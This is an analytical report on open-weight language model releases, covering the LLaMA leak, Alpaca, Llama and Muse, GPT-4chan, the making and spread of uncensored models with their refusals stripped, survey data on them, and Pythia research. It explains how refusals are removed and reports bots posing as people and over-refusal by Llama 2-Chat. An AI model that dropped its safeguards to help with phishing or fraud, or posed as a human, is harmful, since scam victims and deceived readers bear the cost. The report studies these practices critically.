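Touvron and colleagues measured toxicity using about 100,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark. Each version of LLaMA continued every prompt, and an automatic service scored each continuation from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). They then repeated the test with an added instruction to complete the sentence in a polite, respectful and unbiased way.

Meta's researchers concluded that toxicity increases with model size, especially when the prompt asks for a respectful response. Their figures, shown in the table, only loosely support this. On plain prompts, the three smaller versions score almost the same, and only the largest is clearly worse. When asked to be respectful, the 13-billion-parameter version is more toxic than the 33-billion-parameter one. The amount of training text can't explain the largest version's jump in toxicity, since the second largest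 was trained on the same amount.

The instruction also had opposite effects at different sizes, making the three smaller versions less toxic and the largest one more toxic. InstructGPT became less toxic when asked for respectful text, but OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. A base model like LLaMA has not had that training and continues a request for politeness as it would any other text.

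Touvron and colleagues cautioned that they had no control over the scoring service and that other teams had tested their models differently, which made comparisons difficult. They also noted that Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models of very different sizes, had shown no difference in toxicity, so the link with size may hold only within one family of models. They said their tests of toxicity, bias and truthfulness were not enough to fully understand the risks. None of those tests measured whether LLaMA would help someone commit fraud or write malware.

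### The leak

On 3 March 2023, seven days after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the forum 4chan, according to *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* in Computing. A torrent is a small file that lets people download a larger one through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders also share pieces with each other. At 16 bits per weight, the four versions of LLaMA together take up about 235 GB, and the smallest takes up about 13 GB.

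The link spread quickly. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone had filed a request on Meta's own GitHub page to add the link there. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the incident the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and that it still believed its approach balanced responsibility and openness. It also asked GitHub to remove a user's copy for copyright infringement, and the page went offline. Takedown requests work against websites that host files, but a torrent has no central host to receive one. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*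 that Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices.

Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all" because it was still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Meta's rules now restricted only the people who obeyed them. Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more about the trend. He wrote that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each new one in wide circulation gave people another chance to discover a dangerous ability. He expected competition between companies to bring more such releases.

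### Why a widely shared file is hard to keep private

A developer that gives weights to many people depends on every one of them. Suppose each of N recipients leaks the file with probability p, independently of the others. Each then keeps it private with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 recipients and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model. The chance of a leak is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To bring it down to 5%, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to be about 1 in 20,000. Checking email addresses and publications can't establish that someone is that reliable. A single leak is enough to defeat the access limits, because the developer can't recall the copies.

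By July 2022, 668 entities had access to OPT-175B, which gives a real value for N. If each had the same made-up 0.1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 49%. If Vice was right that LLaMA was the first such leak, OPT-175B had stayed private for most of a year.

Luck may explain that, but demand probably mattered too. OPT-175B needs 350 GB of memory at 16 bits, so most people would have had little use for a leaked copy. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA needs 26 GB and did better than GPT-3 on most tests. The chance that a recipient leaks a model probably rises with the number of people who want it and can run it, so limited sharing works worst for the models where it is most needed. The formula also doesn't account for the dozens of people who may have access to the file at a single approved university.

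### Alpaca

Ten days after the leak, a Stanford team published *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that follows instructions. The team started with 175 requests and answers written by people, then had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model generate more in the same style until they had 52,000, which cost less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight data-centre GPUs, for less than $100.

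The team's five student members compared Alpaca with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in a blind test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. That is striking for a $600 model, but the test was small and the judges had helped make Alpaca. The team acknowledged that the evaluation was limited and that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. In one example, Alpaca gave the wrong capital for Tanzania.

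Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research for three reasons. LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures. They put a filter on their public demo and watermarked its output, but recognised that people could get around both by running or training a model themselves. They also argued that the method was so simple that, once they had explained it, publishing the data and code added little risk. EleutherAI had made much the same argument about GPT-3.

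The Stanford team took the Alpaca demo down on 21 March, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", but left the code and data public. By early April more than 2,400 people had copied the code, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). One offshoot, Alpaca-LoRA, could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card. The team had asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights, but this mattered less once LLaMA itself was on BitTorrent.

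Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and the base model was still the main bottleneck. This is a good reason to think the leak made a difference. Anyone with $600 and the weights could repeat the tuning, but very few people could have trained a model like LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues had used 2,048 GPUs for about five months to develop it.

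### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. The two led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They wrote that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread widely, and that it appeared not to have made any meaningful risk assessment beforehand.

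Their main evidence was a comparison with ChatGPT. When asked to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. They said LLaMA also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The comparison is accurate, but ChatGPT was a product trained to refuse some requests, while LLaMA was a base model without that training. The difference comes more from Meta's decision not to train LLaMA to refuse than from the leak, since an approved researcher would have got the same note. Almost anyone could also write such a note unaided, so the example shows that LLaMA would help with fraud, but not that it made fraud much easier.

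The senators' criticism of the leak itself was better supported, because Meta had relied on many recipients to keep a popular file private and a leak was easy to foresee. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or a restricted environment on its own computers. Either would have let researchers study LLaMA without receiving a file they could copy, although work on the model's internals would have required more access than an ordinary API provides. The senators also asked whether Meta had any policy on when a model was too capable to publish.

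In their letter, Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that open models allow research that closed ones do not, and that having more people look for weaknesses can mean that more people fix them. They also warned that closed development could leave AI in the hands of a few companies. They objected, however, that at this stage of the technology, a company could update and control a centralised model when people abused it, but not an open one.

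They were less careful about Alpaca. They said Stanford had withdrawn it over incorrect and troubling answers, but the Gizmodo article they cited, *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs*, also gave cost as a reason, as did the Stanford researchers.

Several people in the AI industry and academia criticised the letter in interviews with VentureBeat. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a threat. He feared that politicians would regulate open source without passing a law, by pressuring companies that host open models. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was building an open replica of LLaMA, said that spammers would not use language models because they had much cheaper methods. That may well be true of bulk spam, but it is a weaker answer to the senators' own example, a personal appeal to one victim, where a convincing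 message matters more.

Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam, but did not consider its release an unacceptable risk. He said LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and better but not dramatically bigger than earlier open ones. He also pointed to Falcon, a newer and better open model from a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates, and concluded that withholding LLaMA would not have made much difference.

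LLaMA improved on earlier open models by more than its size suggests. Its largest version had about three times as many parameters as GPT-NeoX-20B, but it scored 63.4% on MMLU, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored 33.6% and guessing gets about 25%. Falcon is better evidence for Manning's view, because it suggests that a similarly capable open model would have appeared within a few months even without the leak.

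Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat. At a staff meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI research".

### Llama 2 and its successors

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, six weeks after the letter. It let businesses use the weights and replaced case-by-case approval with a licence that listed forbidden uses. McDuff and colleagues note that in Llama 2 and Llama 3 these included promoting or facilitating harassment. This approach was closer to BLOOM's than to the one Meta had taken with OPT-175B.

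The other change was refusal training. Llama 2-Chat declined to write a scam email much like the note in the senators' letter, so Meta now had an answer to their comparison. But Meta also published the untuned base model, and someone who wanted help with a scam could still use that after some instruction tuning.

Users soon complained that the chat version was too cautious. For example, it sometimes refused to explain how to "kill" a computer program, apparently because of the violent word. Meta had already seen signs of this problem in its own tests. The complaints gave hobbyists a reason to make chat models without refusals, which they could build from Meta's base models.

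Meta kept publishing weights for nearly two more years. It released Llama 3 in April 2024 and said it had substantially reduced false refusals. A version with 405 billion parameters followed that July, and Llama 4 came out in April 2025. Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to the benchmarks used to judge it, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta then reorganised its AI work. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer.

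### Muse: closed first, then partly open

Meta released the new group's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without public weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Muse Spark ran Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners could try it through an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it even more closed than rival companies' paid models, which any customer could use. The change worried developers who had built products on Llama. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models in future, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

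Meta kept that promise in October, though not with its best models. On 12 October it introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents as its most capable models. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, and subscribers to its coding product, Muse Code, can use Muse Wonder Full. Three days later Meta published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

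Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for any one token. This makes it much faster than its full size would suggest, but a computer still has to hold all the weights, which take up about 1,630 GB at 16 bits and 408 GB at 4 bits. Meta advertises the model for Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, a high-end desktop computer, so an individual can run it, but not on a laptop that could handle the smallest LLaMA.

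In late 2026, Meta therefore sells access to its strongest models and gives away the weights of a weaker one. This partly resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, because Meta ran a Spark model on its own servers for six months, where it could observe and correct misuse, before it published weights from the same line.

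## Chat models made without refusals, and how copies spread

EleutherAI and Meta published base models that had not been trained to refuse, and other people soon used the weights to build models that answered requests commercial chatbots declined. In 2022, a YouTuber started the first big argument about this with a model that imitated an abusive forum. Hobbyists made building such models a regular practice in 2023. By 2026, Hugging Face hosted thousands of uncensored models, most of them repackaged copies.

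### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos explaining AI research, released one about GPT-4chan, a model he had made by fine-tuning GPT-J on posts from a 4chan board where many users express racist and antisemitic views. He had then used the model to run bots that posted on the same board as if they were people. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, according to The Gradient (2022). Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download, with a strong warning in the documentation against using it in the real world without strict limits.

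GPT-J had no refusals to remove, but Kilcher's fine-tuning gave it a strong tendency to produce abusive text. One person prompted the public demo with harmless tweets four times and got offensive text three times, including a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

Most critics objected to the bots more than to the model. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer wrote that they could understand training a model on 4chan data but not letting it post 30,000 unfiltered messages. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, agreed, and added that no ethics board would have approved exposing teenagers to such posts without their knowledge. She also objected to letting anyone download the model freely. She wanted models like it shared only with people who describe their project and sign an agreement, as medical researchers often do with sensitive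 data.

Kilcher asked her to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. That is a fair question about any release. The Gradient replied that the model was already tuned to produce hate speech, which saved work for anyone who wanted a bot to produce it, and that a lack of proven harm a few days after release meant very little. The project had taken about three months, so the model probably did save work, though Kilcher had not published the code for the bots.

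Clément Delangue called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", Fortune (2022) reported, but Hugging Face at first kept the model online. The company required Kilcher's documentation and video to warn about the model's problems, and it did not let visitors run the model directly on the page. Delangue thought researchers could learn from comparing it with other models. After more complaints, Hugging Face rushed out a feature for restricting access to a model, and soon afterwards it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

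Kilcher also pointed out that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient noted that on the multiple-choice version both models did worse than random guessing. Fine-tuning may have raised GPT-4chan's score just by making its answers more random. *Automated Trolling*, an essay on the episode, took the result as good evidence that the test was flawed, and counted that as a legitimate contribution to research. Kilcher could have made the same contribution by publishing the scores without the weights.

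### WizardLM-Uncensored

The next uncensored models were chat assistants. After the LLaMA leak, hobbyists and academics built many chat models the way Stanford built Alpaca, by training on answers from OpenAI's models. Those answers included refusals, so the new models learned to refuse too. Eric Hartford, a software engineer, compared this to a big brother teaching a little brother.

In 2023 Hartford took the training examples for one such model, WizardLM, and removed the refusals and the answers he considered biased. He then trained LLaMA on what was left and published the result, WizardLM-Uncensored, in several sizes.

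In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford describes one of the refusals he removed from the training data. Someone had asked for help hiding the words "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success, as part of a spy puzzle, and the answer declined to assist with espionage. A model trained on enough examples like this will refuse many harmless requests.

### The case for models that always answer

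Hartford accepts that a popular public chatbot should resist dangerous questions, but he defends uncensored models that people run for themselves. His essay remains one of the most complete arguments for them.

Hartford's first argument is cultural. He saw ChatGPT's refusals as following American law and popular culture, with a progressive slant, and he thinks every religious and political group deserves its own model. Ideas of what a model should refuse do vary between countries, but removing the refusals doesn't give a Christian or Muslim group a model that reflects its values, because much of the model's outlook still comes from its pretraining data and the remaining examples. A reader asked in the comments how Hartford could remove bias without adding his own.

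Hartford proposes that each group add its own rules to a model that has none. This is a good reason for developers to want an instruction-tuned model without refusals, but a weaker reason for everyone else to use one unmodified.

His second argument is that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. Novelists write about murder and torture, and adults may want erotic fiction, which is lawful. The complaint is justified, but developers can also address it by training models to refuse less often, as Meta said it had done with Llama 3. That would help novelists without helping fraudsters. It won't satisfy everyone, because some companies will not want to be known for erotic fiction.

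Hartford also argues that wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one. The developer of a tool that removes refusals made a similar point to NPR, comparing AI models to search engines, WYSU reported. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US government, has seen uncensored models cheerfully praise a user's idea of making a bomb, which search engines don't do. He worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact.

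Hunter also sees legitimate uses, such as police simulating possible attacks, and security researchers have similar needs. Vetted access of the kind Oakden-Rayner proposed could serve such professionals but would do little for amateurs. The LLaMA leak also showed that vetting can fail badly once many people have the file.

Ownership is probably the argument that persuades most users. Hartford compares a model to his toaster, which toasts when he wants it to, and says he does not want a program on his own computer "arguing with me". It is hard to disagree when a request affects only the person asking. The comparison is weaker when the request is for a phishing email, because the recipient has no say in the matter. Hartford answers that users are responsible for what they do with a model, just as they are with a knife or a lighter. But a victim would struggle to find out who wrote the email,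 let alone which model they used.

The tool's developer also has a broader political objection, that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would make their power permanent. This concern is serious, and EleutherAI shared part of it. But uncensored models only partly reduce dependence on large companies, because those companies still decide which original models to publish. 10a Labs found that Meta, Google and Mistral made the originals behind 84% of the uncensored models it traced to Western developers, and that Alibaba's share among the Chinese ones was 80%.

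### Mistral 7B and the Dolphin family

In September 2023 the French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, a small and capable model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It also published a chat version, which it said had no moderation mechanism. Critics objected that it readily answered questions about killing people, which rival chatbots refused, and that a well-funded company should have dealt with this before release. Mistral said it wanted to work with the community on guardrails.

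Mistral's candour helped businesses decide whether to put the model in front of customers, but it did not limit what other users could do. The release also shows that hobbyists were not the only source of chat models without refusals. Meta had at least published a chat model with refusals alongside its unrestricted base model, whereas Mistral left users to add any refusals themselves.

Hartford later created Dolphin, a family of uncensored chat models built on several companies' weights, including Mistral's. It became the most widely used family in the applications that 10a Labs examined, powering 499 of 1,643 (30%). 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience. A popular registry offers Dolphin by default, so a programmer can install it with a single command.

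Dolphin also became a commercial product. Venice.ai, which commissioned a version from Hartford, charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its uncensored model and sells it alongside mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Hobbyists made 73 repackaged copies of the version Venice commissioned. 10a Labs also found 77 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use either this model or Venice's API, including at least one imitation of the criminal chatbot WormGPT.

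Few companies seem to have followed Venice's example. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a large service that resells access to models. So most people who want one have to download it or use an application built by someone who has.

### Removal becomes automatic

Hartford's method required a set of training examples and the hardware to train on them. Editing refusals out of a finished model required a good understanding of how models work internally, until a free program automated the process in late 2025.

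In October 2025, 10a Labs found no models made with the program. In November it found 132, more than half of that month's new uncensored models. Before the program came out, people published about 89 new uncensored models a month. In the four and a half months after its release, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that making such a model once took a senior data scientist and now takes a $400 laptop.

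Use of uncensored models began to rise in mid-2025, before the removal of refusals became automatic. GitHub users were creating about 30 applications a month with these models in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase coincided with improvements in the registry that made models easy to install. A larger supply of uncensored models probably makes little difference to people who already had one that worked. It matters more for new and stronger models, because someone can now publish an uncensored version soon after release. Some developers are trying to make refusals harder to remove.

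### The 10a Labs survey

10a Labs published its survey in September 2026. It covers models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, so it misses the first WizardLM-Uncensored models. The team searched for 55 keywords, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 accounts known for this work. They found 17,727 candidates.

OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% of them as irrelevant. It classified the remaining 12,360 as follows:

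| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Blends of several models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing refusals or similar purposes | 178 |

The 3,471 original models have 8,164 compressed copies, mostly quantized, for an average of about 2.4 each, but some originals have far more than others. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average is about 1.9.

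Only 24% of the people who produce uncensored models also copy them. Most producers (61%) published a single model. Copying is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest of these accounts takes public requests and has converted 2,905 uncensored models, partly by automation.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity and document-processing tools made up 16% each. Another 92 applications, or about 6%, were specifically for sexual role-play or stories, although people can use general chatbots for those too.

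It classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous and had no category for harmless ones, so a document-processing tool counts as ambiguous even if nobody misuses it.

The 25% figure is a share of public projects, not of users or harm done. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, or roughly seven each, so most probably have few users. Serious criminals may also keep their code private. No person checked a sample of the classifier's decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. The survey's counts of copies are more reliable than its judgements about intent, because a repackaged file is much easier to recognise than a malicious purpose.

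### Why deleting an original leaves its copies

A compressed copy contains its own full set of weights, so copies on other accounts still work if Hugging Face deletes the original.

If Hugging Face deleted all 3,471 originals in the survey, it would remove about 30% of the 11,635 originals and copies, leaving 8,164 usable copies. Deleting the copies held by the three largest copying accounts would remove 4,205 files and involve three accounts instead of over a thousand. For this reason, 10a Labs calls copying the narrowest point in the chain. But deleting only copies would leave the originals online, and anyone could compress them again.

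Removing one particular model completely is harder still, because the site has to find every copy. If it finds and deletes each of n files with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is:

P(survival) = 1 − qⁿ

If q is 90%, for example, an original with no copies has a 10% chance of surviving. With two copies, n is 3 and the chance that at least one file survives is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With nine copies, it is about 65%. Real copies often have similar names, which makes them easier to find together than the formula assumes, but the formula also leaves out files on other sites and on people's own computers.

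By the time Hugging Face disabled the download of GPT-4chan, people had already posted copies elsewhere. More recently, one of the three big copying accounts, which had published 936 compressed models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected data. 10a Labs says copies of these models remain elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

### How uncensored are they?

A name like "uncensored" is only the publisher's claim, which Sokhansanj tested on a sample of models. He also searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" and found 8,608 repositories (folders in which users publish models) from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025.

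People had downloaded these models about 43 million times, compared with 38 million downloads for a single popular model from Alibaba. The site counts a new download each time someone sets a model up on another machine, so the number of users is smaller. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads.

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to each of 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. He had DeepSeek R1 draft the requests and then edited them himself, avoiding well-known test sets that people might have used to make the uncensored models. GPT-5 judged whether each model complied fully or partly. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand, and GPT-5's judgments of whether the model had complied matched his on 99.7% of them.

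The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. For requests such as writing phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Size made little difference, and one model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of several larger ones.

The gap is too large to result from which models he happened to choose, but the exact figures depend on that choice. The five unmodified models were not the originals of all 20 modified ones, so he did not compare each model before and after modification. One of the five, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of requests, and the other four averaged about 14%. Even the modified models failed to comply with a fifth of the requests, so "uncensored" often means that a model refuses much less, rather than never.

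The 80% figure covers requests of very different seriousness. Sokhansanj based some requests on Chinese rules about political content and others on the EU's AI Act. Some answers that count as unsafe compliance under the Chinese rules would be ordinary political speech in Europe, which gives some support to Hartford's point about culture. The test did not check whether the answers were correct or useful.

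Sokhansanj found that repositories labelled as quantized made up 47.5% of the total but only 10.1% of downloads. This suggests that most people download the full-size files, but the 10.1% is probably too low, because he warns that many repositories lack clear labels and he counted those as full-size. He also found that the account 10a Labs identified as the largest copier had 21.5% of all downloads by itself, which is hard to reconcile with a 10.1% share for all quantized repositories.

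### Why published counts differ

There is no agreed number of uncensored models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives another figure, based on the tags publishers attach to their models.

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Originals and copies found by keyword, up to September 2025 |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Originals only, January 2024 to March 2026 |
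| 10a Labs | 12,360 | Originals, copies, blends and datasets, same period |
| WYSU | Over 6,000 | Models with refusals edited out of the weights, 2026 |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | Models with tags for removed safeguards, July 2026 |

Copies explain a large part of the difference. If someone publishes one uncensored model and three other people upload compressed versions, Sokhansanj counts four repositories, while 10a Labs counts one original and three copies. Both figures are correct, but only the 10a Labs method can show how many different models there are. Its count is still approximate, because 10a Labs also counts repositories and does not compare the weights inside them.

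The choice of keywords also affects the count. Sokhansanj searched for "roleplay", but a role-play model may still refuse dangerous requests. He filtered his results by type of model but did not check each one for missing refusals. 10a Labs tried to check its candidates and discarded 30% of them. If the same share of Sokhansanj's 8,608 were irrelevant, about 6,000 would remain. Keyword searches can also miss models with ordinary names.

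Classifiers can find more models, but they add their own errors. The cybercrime study *Consiglieres in the Shadow* used one to find about 11,000.

10a Labs reports, from an early version of Sokhansanj's paper, that the models tested complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The figure in the published version is 80.0%.

Growth is safer to measure with figures from one source and one method. Hugging Face listed about 600 models with refusals edited out in 2024 and more than 6,000 in 2026, according to WYSU. Even if the labels are imperfect, labelling alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise.

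### What the hosting sites forbid

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) explains why these sites are difficult to moderate. A model can contain harmful material, as an ordinary upload can, but it is also a tool with many possible uses. GPT-4chan was a fairly easy case because its main output was abuse. A general assistant that doesn't refuse requests is a harder case because the same model may help with both a novel and a scam.

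A year after GPT-4chan, Hugging Face revised its rules. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value, both in what users see and in how the site's content represents people. The current rules forbid sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, harassment, hate speech and terrorist material, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* by ConductAtlas, which archives company policies. They also forbid content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

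Before uploading anything to Hugging Face, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to make child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas. Hugging Face can remove content and close accounts. GitHub bans any sexualised depiction of minors, explicitly including written fantasies and AI-generated content.

These clauses deal with what a model contains, produces or could help someone make, and none mentions refusals. A strict reading of the duty to minimise risk could rule out many uncensored models, because removing refusals makes a model more likely to write such material. The ban on generating malicious code could cover almost any good coding model if Hugging Face ignored the publisher's intentions. But the company has left thousands of uncensored models online, so it evidently does not apply either clause that broadly.

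How a model is marketed seems to affect whether Hugging Face removes it. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that the company had removed one model advertised for cyberattacks while many others with similar tags remained, and questioned whether it was following its own policy. Removing openly criminal advertising is worthwhile, but a publisher can avoid removal by describing the same weights more blandly. Enforcement also depends partly on users. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion about it. This helps transparency but may also draw attention to the model.

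A ban on one site can also move files to another. After a model-sharing site banned image models of real people, which users had used to make nonconsensual pornography, its users organised to save the models by downloading them and uploading them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported.

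## Pythia and what research has gained

EleutherAI argued in 2021 that publishing weights would enable more safety research. In 2023 it released Pythia, a set of base models designed for research, and scientists were still using them in late 2026. Much of what they have learned depended on published training data and checkpoints as well as weights, and only a small part required models without refusals.

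### Sixteen models with a shared history

EleutherAI trained 16 Pythia models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained one model of each size on the Pile, its public collection of English text, and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each set, EleutherAI used the same text in the same order for all eight models.

At each training step, a model processed 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Training took 143,000 steps:

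143,000 × 2,097,152 ≈ 300 billion tokens

EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model: one before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step (143 in total). *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compares this with at least 30 for each GPT-Neo model, eight for BLOOM and two for OPT.

| Feature | Question it lets a researcher ask |
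|---|---|
| Eight sizes with a consistent design | Does an ability or flaw appear only in larger models? |
| Two versions of the Pile | What does repeated text do to a model? |
| The same data order | Do two models differ because of their size, or because of what they read and when? |
| 154 checkpoints | When in training does something appear? |
| Public data, and a tool that reproduces every batch | What had the model read by then, and what would happen if it read something else? |

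Biderman and colleagues cared more about consistency than performance. For example, they used the same layer arrangement in every model, although earlier work had advised against it below 6 billion parameters. To their surprise, the models still did about as well as OPT models of the same size. They also found no clear benefit from removing duplicates from the training data, although other researchers had. The team then used the models for three experiments that they said no earlier set of models would have allowed.

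### Swapping pronouns near the end of training

Language models pick up stereotypes from their training text, such as which jobs men and women do. To test how much pronouns contribute, the Pythia team went back to checkpoints with 7% of training, or 21 billion tokens, remaining. It then repeated the rest of training on the same text, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. It did this for models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it also repeated the last 21% of training this way.

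The team measured the effect with two tests. WinoBias checks whether a model matches pronouns to occupations in a stereotyped way. Every retrained model did this less often than the original, and the largest went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. CrowS-Pairs compares the probability a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence with the probability it assigns to a less stereotyped version. Bias fell on this test too, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased before retraining. Retraining barely changed the models' general language ability.

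This is good evidence that pronouns in the training text influence bias, because the team changed nothing else. Changing the pronouns is less convincing as a remedy, since a model that favours the opposite stereotype is still biased. The team also had to adapt both tests, which other researchers had designed for different kinds of models. It was unsure whether the fluctuations in the CrowS-Pairs scores came from the models or from the test.

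Someone with only the final weights could have fine-tuned Pythia on altered text, but couldn't have replayed the end of its training. Replaying it required the training data, the order of that data and a checkpoint to resume from.

### Where memorised passages come from

Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, which is a problem if the text is private. Several members of the Pythia team expected models to memorise more of the text used late in training. If that were true, a developer could protect private text by placing it early.

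To find out, the team gave a model the first 32 tokens of every passage in the training data and counted a passage as memorised if the model produced the next 32 correctly. There were about 146 million passages (143,000 × 1,024).

Suppose memorised passages turn up at a constant average rate of λ per batch, independently of each other. The number in a batch then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the probability of finding exactly k is:

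P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) ÷ k!

If λ were 2, for example, about 14% of batches would contain no memorised passages and 27% would contain exactly two. Those percentages would be the same at the beginning and the end of training.

The results for the 12-billion-parameter model fit this pattern very closely, so the order of the text had little effect on what the model memorised. A developer therefore can't keep the model from memorising a passage by moving it elsewhere in the training data. The team still suggests putting sensitive text at the start, because the developer can then check for memorisation before training ends.

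The length of 32 tokens was largely arbitrary, and testing every reasonable length would have taken about as much computation as training all the models again. The experiment required both the weights and the training text in its original order, and Meta did not publish the training text for Llama 2.

### When the number of mentions starts to matter

Earlier studies had found that models answer questions better when their training text mentions the subject often. Those studies relied heavily on GPT-J and BLOOM, which have public training data but few checkpoints, so they could not show when the link appears during training.

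Biderman and colleagues gave Pythia simple arithmetic problems and trivia questions at different stages of training. For each checkpoint, they counted how often the relevant numbers or names had occurred in the text the model had read so far. Accuracy began to track these counts after 65,000 steps, or 45% of training, but only in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common tenth of numbers and the rarest tenth widened as training went on.

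The smaller models rarely answered correctly, so the test had little chance of finding a link in them. The result is also only a correlation. A researcher could test for cause and effect by adding mentions of a fact and repeating part of the training, as the team did with pronouns.

The finding lets developers count mentions of a fact in the training data to estimate whether a model of a given size will learn it. It also suggests that removing text about a dangerous subject might keep a model from learning it. EleutherAI and others later tested this idea in the Deep Ignorance experiment.

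### Finding a fact inside a model

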